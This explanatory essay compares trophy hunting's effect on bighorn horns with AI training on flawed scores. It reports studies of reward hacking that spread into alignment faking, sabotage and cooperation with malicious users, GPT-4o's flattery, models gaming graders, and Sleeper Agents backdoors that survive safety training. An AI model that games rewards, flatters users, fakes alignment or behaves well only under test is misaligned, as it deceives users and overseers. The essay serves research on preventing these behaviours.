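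A model with a large capacity can learn to be helpful or only to look helpful, and we can't tell from its capacity which one training will produce. If the training signal rewards both equally, training won't favour being helpful. If the signal rewards looking helpful more, as users' ratings of GPT-4o apparently did, training will favour looking helpful over being helpful.

The comparison with trophy hunting assumes much less than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does. Horns don't learn, so the gap between what evolution shaped and what a brain learned doesn't arise. The comparison requires only that later generations inherit some of what the selector chose, which Pope and Byrnes don't dispute. *The evolution argument sucks*, a recent and otherwise scathing critique, also accepts that a process can select for one thing and produce something that wants another. It argues that any stronger conclusion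 should now rest on experiments with AI models, because even poor direct evidence is better than an analogy with evolution.

### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Experiments have shown that reward hacking can bring other faults with it. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had given a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks the company actually used. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, though the training had rewarded none of these behaviours.

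A breeder would call this a correlated response. It may have happened because cheating and the other misbehaviour depend on some of the same parameters, as the score and honesty did in the two-parameter example. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The researchers also found that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that the spread depends on how the model interprets cheating as well as on which actions earn reward. Neither Lande's equation nor the ten-round example includes interpretation.

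The Anthropic team described the cheats to its model beforehand, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in normal development. Vaid's experiments with teams of agents suggest that agents could learn about cheats without researchers describing them, since many copied a cheat after seeing it in a teammate's accepted work. Rad and colleagues expect checking to get worse as programming tasks get harder, because the tests cover less of what matters and AI models increasingly write the tests.

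Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models on human feedback, has long preferred animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy for AI training. He has argued that if people were carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction, they would probably turn out that way, at least within the present range of human ability. Yet he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

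The experiments support Christiano's premise about gaming, though they can't show that gaming would lead to a takeover, let alone within three years. His view also shows that someone can reject the comparison with natural selection and still be very worried. Breeding works well when the breeder can see the trait that matters, but gradient descent doesn't make honesty easier to see.

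## Can the shift be prevented or reversed?

Wildlife managers can probably keep trophy hunting from shrinking horns by making sure enough fast-growing rams breed before hunters shoot them. Once the genes have changed, though, recovery takes generations. AI developers can go back to an earlier model almost at once, but prevention may be harder for them, because models with the quality they want have no natural advantage to offset selection on a flawed score.

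### Stricter rules or fewer rams shot

*Can phenotypic rescue from harvest refuges buffer wild sheep from selective hunting?*, which covers 1974 to 2011, reports that any Alberta resident could buy a licence to shoot one legal ram a year, and that about 80 more licences went to non-residents. Only the supply of legal rams limited the kill. Neighbouring British Columbia has used several different rules, so researchers have often compared the two provinces.

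*Harvest Regulations and Artificial Selection on Horn Size in Male Bighorn Sheep* (Hengeveld and Festa-Bianchet, 2011) analysed the horns of rams that hunters shot in British Columbia between 1975 and 2003. Horn size at a given age declined over that period in California bighorns, which hunters could take at a three-quarter curl, but showed no decline in Rocky Mountain bighorns, which hunters mostly took at full curl. This fits the idea that stricter rules protect horn size, but the difference between the two types of sheep could have other causes.

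A stricter size rule has a weakness too, because under every rule in the study hunters shot the fastest-growing rams youngest, before large horns could help them mate. Rams shot under the full-curl rule were on average less than a year older than those shot under the three-quarter-curl rule. The full-curl rule may even make the hunt more selective for each ram killed. Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud report that under a full-curl rule, rams shot at four had grown 47 cm of horn in their second and third years, while those shot at nine had grown 32 cm, or 32 per cent less. Where hunters could take any ram, the difference was about 8 per cent.

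A full-curl rule therefore helps mainly because few rams meet it. At Ram Mountain it cut the kill by almost 90%, and the genetic decline stopped. Hunters' records don't reliably show whether such a change works elsewhere. *Horn growth appears to decline under intense trophy hunting* points out that when Alberta moved its Westcastle-Yarrow area to full curl in 1996, the average horn size of the rams shot there was bound to rise because hunters could no longer take the smaller ones.

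Shooting fewer rams is a more direct remedy. *Changes in horn size of Stone's sheep over four decades* (Douhard, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues, 2016) compared two large regions of British Columbia over 37 years. Under heavy hunting, early horn growth fell by 12 per cent and the number of rams that hunters took fell by 45 per cent. Under lighter hunting, neither changed detectably. Horns in the heavily hunted region also became shorter for a given thickness at the base. Hunters select for length more than thickness, so this change fits selection by hunters better than a general food shortage. But the team compared only two regions and had no genetic data, so it couldn't rule out other differences between the regions as the cause.

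Some critics have blamed Alberta's shrinking horns on crowding after hunters began taking fewer ewes. The Ram Mountain researchers reply in a blog post, *Like it or not intense trophy hunting* (2016), that horns held steady in the more lightly hunted parts of British Columbia, even though hunters took no ewes there. This reply is weaker than it looks, because if hunters there had never taken ewes, no drop in the ewe hunt could have made crowding worse.

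A rough comparison shows how much the harvest rate affects a ram's chance of survival. Hunters in the Yukon take an estimated 27 per cent of legal Dall's rams each year. Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud calculate that a ram there that becomes legal at five has a 27 per cent chance of living to the mating season at seven, compared with 69 per cent for one that stays illegal. They assume that Dall's rams die of natural causes as often as bighorns do. At Ram Mountain, the figures were 8 and 60 per cent. Fast growth cut a ram's chances by a factor of more than seven at Ram Mountain and about two and a half in the Yukon. The difference is partly due to Yukon rams becoming legal a year later.

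Switzerland sets ibex quotas for narrow age classes and penalizes hunters who shoot a male outside their assigned class. A male with fast-growing horns therefore doesn't become a legal target any earlier than his slower-growing rivals. Males shot at five to seven years old had horns only 1 to 3 per cent longer than older males had grown by the same age, and horn size didn't change over time.

In Alberta, government biologists proposed new rules to reduce selection for small horns, but Conservation Frontlines reported in 2019 that the provincial government had rejected them. Braiding Knowledges Canada's *Long-term monitoring of harvested mountain ungulates to improve their conservation* (2025) still recommends limiting hunting pressure and closing the season earlier.

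### Putting less weight on a score

Easing hunting pressure helps sheep partly because rams with long horns win more mates, and this advantage can outweigh the effect of light hunting. Nothing comparable favours honesty in an AI model, so giving a flawed score less weight won't move the model back towards honesty unless the developer also adds some pressure in that direction.

In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, gaming the score rose from 10 to 86 per cent of attempts in ten rounds. If the developer halves the weight on the reward, gaming still reaches 86 per cent, but it takes 20 rounds.

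A penalty for departing from the original model can set a real limit. Developers often add one, and in its standard form each behaviour eventually settles at a share proportional to:

original share × e^(reward ÷ λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. In the same example, gaming settles at 14 per cent when λ is 1, and at 86 per cent when λ is 0.1. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so a setting strong enough to hold back gaming also holds back improvements that the developer wants.

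Stopping early can work very well if the developer knows when to stop. In the earlier example, where one trick always fooled the checker, a developer who stopped at round seven would have kept nearly all the benefit. The answers got worse after that, but the pass rate didn't show it, so the developer would have had to check a sample of answers another way.

### Rams from protected land

Rams from national parks could replace some of the genes that hunters remove nearby. Lassis, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues simulated this with one hunted herd and one protected herd in *Genetic rescue from protected areas is modulated by migration, hunting rate* (2023). They based the simulated sheep on data from Ram Mountain and from Sheep River, a small protected area surrounded by hunted land.

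Each year a simulated ram may travel to the other herd for the mating season, and he returns home if he survives. Rams with longer horns father more lambs, and lambs inherit breeding values from both parents. In the hunted area, hunters shoot a fixed share of the rams whose horns measure at least 76.8 cm. In the simulations reported below, 35 per cent of the migration took place during the hunting season.

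| Legal rams shot each year | Migration compared with Sheep River | Fall in breeding value for horn length over 60 years | Runs with genetic rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Half the rate | 1.03 cm | 3 of 10 |
| 70% | Half the rate | 2.62 cm | 7 of 10 |
| 70% | The same rate | 1.32 cm | 9 of 10 |

Lassis and colleagues counted a run as rescued if breeding values ended clearly higher than they would have without migration, even if they had still fallen. Rescue was less common under light hunting, probably because migrants had less of a decline to offset.

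The timing of migration also mattered. When hunters shot 70 per cent of legal rams each year and rams migrated at half the Sheep River rate, rescue occurred in eight of ten runs if all migration happened after the season closed, but in four of ten if 70 per cent of it happened during the season. With so few runs, that difference could be luck, but breeding values also fell further as more of the migration overlapped with the season.

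Heavy hunting also lowered the protected herd's breeding value. It fell by 0.70 cm when 70 per cent of the migration overlapped with the hunting season, because hunters shot large-horned rams that would otherwise have gone home to breed. These declines are probably underestimates, because horns in the model evolve to be longer without hunting, whereas Lassis and colleagues think real horns would stay about the same.

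Hunters in Alberta appear to intercept migrating rams. *Testing the importance of harvest refuges for phenotypic rescue of trophy-hunted populations* (Poisson, Festa-Bianchet and Pelletier, 2020) analysed 5,826 rams that hunters shot over 39 years. The number shot rose in the last ten days of the season, in late October, when rams begin their breeding migrations. Rams shot in those days were on average 17 per cent closer to a refuge than rams shot earlier. Poisson and colleagues recommend closing the season ten days earlier.

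The evidence is less clear that an earlier closure would keep horns from shrinking. *Effects of hunting pressure and timing of harvest on bighorn sheep* compared areas with and without a late-October peak in the kill, and horns shrank by similar amounts in both. In the areas without a peak, the age of rams shot did not rise over the years, which suggests that horn growth may have slowed less there. But those areas probably had less hunting overall, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

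AI developers can protect both a test and a model from selection. A held-out test, which they don't use to train or choose models, can show whether a gain on the main score extends beyond that score. To restore anything that selection has removed, developers need a model they didn't choose by the score, such as a saved base model. Storing that model costs little compared with training it, and they can resume work from it at any time.

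Both kinds of protection can be incomplete, as the park herd's was. If developers consult the held-out test in every round and let it influence their choices, they are selecting on it. If they train the saved model on the outputs of models they selected by score, it may pick up those models' traits, even if the data never mentions those traits. Keeping the held-out results from the people choosing models until the choice is final is like closing the hunting season before rams leave the park.

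### Culling small-antlered deer

In *Can compensatory culling offset undesirable evolutionary consequences of trophy hunting?*, Mysterud and Bischof (2010) simulated the central European practice of culling young red deer with small antlers while trophy hunting continues.

In their model, hunters take 15 per cent of the males each year. A fixed number of these must be trophies (males with at least 12 antler points), and hunters take the rest at random. Local hunters also cull a share of the yearling males whose antlers fall below a set size. Mysterud and Bischof ran each combination of settings 50 times, and each run simulated 50 years without hunting followed by 100 years with it.

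When hunters took five trophies a year, the best culling policy brought the number of trophy males slightly above what it would have been without trophy hunting. With eight trophies a year, the best policy recovered only 20 to 30 per cent of the loss. Recovering even part of the loss required culling a large share of the small-antlered yearlings. For about the first 25 years, culling could make trophy males scarcer, because it removed young deer before the population had time to evolve larger antlers. If managers set the size limit for culling too high, they culled most of the yearlings and ended up with fewer trophies.

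Culling works only if antler size is heritable and a yearling's antlers predict his adult antlers. When Mysterud and Bischof set heritability to zero, culling mostly made matters worse. The evidence that young antlers predict adult ones is fairly good, but it comes from few animals. In a study of 51 male red deer, the number of antler points at age three correlated at 0.78 with the number at age eight. Managers cull at age one, though, when the prediction is probably weaker.

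There is little evidence from real herds. Festa-Bianchet and Mysterud cite a study that found no long-term decline in red deer antlers in Hungary, where managers cull small-antlered males. But hunting there doesn't select strongly against large antlers, so there may have been little for culling to offset. Mysterud and Bischof also cite antlers in Detmold castle in Germany that date from the late seventeenth to the early nineteenth century and are not notably larger than those of deer in the area today. They call this evidence somewhat anecdotal.

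They also warn that a male whose antlers grow fast at first but stay small in adulthood would survive the cull as a yearling and later be of no interest to trophy hunters. Culling and trophy hunting together could favour deer that neither managers nor hunters want.

The closest practice in AI is to select on several measures at once, which helps more when the measures make different mistakes. In the earlier best-of-16 example, selecting on one score that had a correlation of 0.6 with the target raised the target by 1.06 standard deviations. Averaging two such scores increases the gain to 1.29 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.10 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. OpenAI's user ratings and A/B tests were probably closer to the second case, since both measured what users liked.

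Discarding weak candidates early carries the same risk as culling yearlings, because an early score may not predict how good a model will become. Changing the tests each round isn't a dependable solution either. In Eicher's simulation, adapting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs, without changing anything else, lowered the models' value.

### Going back to an earlier model

Ending the selection doesn't quickly restore an animal population, as Pigeon and colleagues found at Ram Mountain. If the natural advantage of long horns were a quarter as strong as the pressure from hunting, undoing 23 years of heavy hunting would take about 92 years. Tusklessness should decline faster, since only half of a tuskless mother's daughters inherit it. But if hunting completely removes a gene variant, the variant can return only through migrants or a new mutation.

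A saved checkpoint is an exact copy of the earlier model, including anything that later training removed, so developers can restore it in a way that wildlife managers cannot restore the herd of 1973. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it returned users to an earlier version within days.

A rollback helps only if someone notices the problem. Users easily spotted the flattery in ordinary conversation, although OpenAI's own evaluations had missed it. A fault that appears once in thousands of tasks, or only when a model detects no signs of a test, could go unnoticed until the developer has built several more models from the faulty one. Rolling back would then mean losing all the useful improvements in the later models.

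Rolling back to an old checkpoint also leaves the cause in place, so the fault will probably return if the developer trains again with the same data and flawed reward. A manager who restocked a mountain with rams from a park but kept the old hunting rule would have the same problem. The faulty model's outputs may also be in the training data for its successors, in which case the developer has to find and remove them to complete the rollback.

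### Training the fault away

Developers can instead keep the current model and train it to behave better. In the gaming example, suppose the developer notices the problem after 20 rounds, when 99.7 per cent of attempts game the score, and swaps the two rewards so that honest work earns 1.0 and gaming 0.6. After another 20 rounds, gaming is back to 10 per cent, and after 40 it is down to about 0.004 per cent. The repair takes as many rounds as the damage did, provided the corrected scoring detects every case of gaming. Any form it misses keeps its full reward and can spread as the others decline.

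Some unwanted traits are easy to remove. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in such models. This is a favourable case, because the faults were recent and the researchers knew what had caused them.

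Other faults persist in situations that the retraining doesn't cover. For example, in Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking, the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent, even after safety training on ordinary conversations.

The clearest case of persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Further training on prompts that had provoked the misbehaviour taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were. Ordinary selection on a score is unlikely to produce such a clear trigger, but a model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test would present a similar problem.

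Retraining can hide a fault from the tests used to check whether the repair worked. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the fault avoids that risk, if the developer can work out when the fault began.
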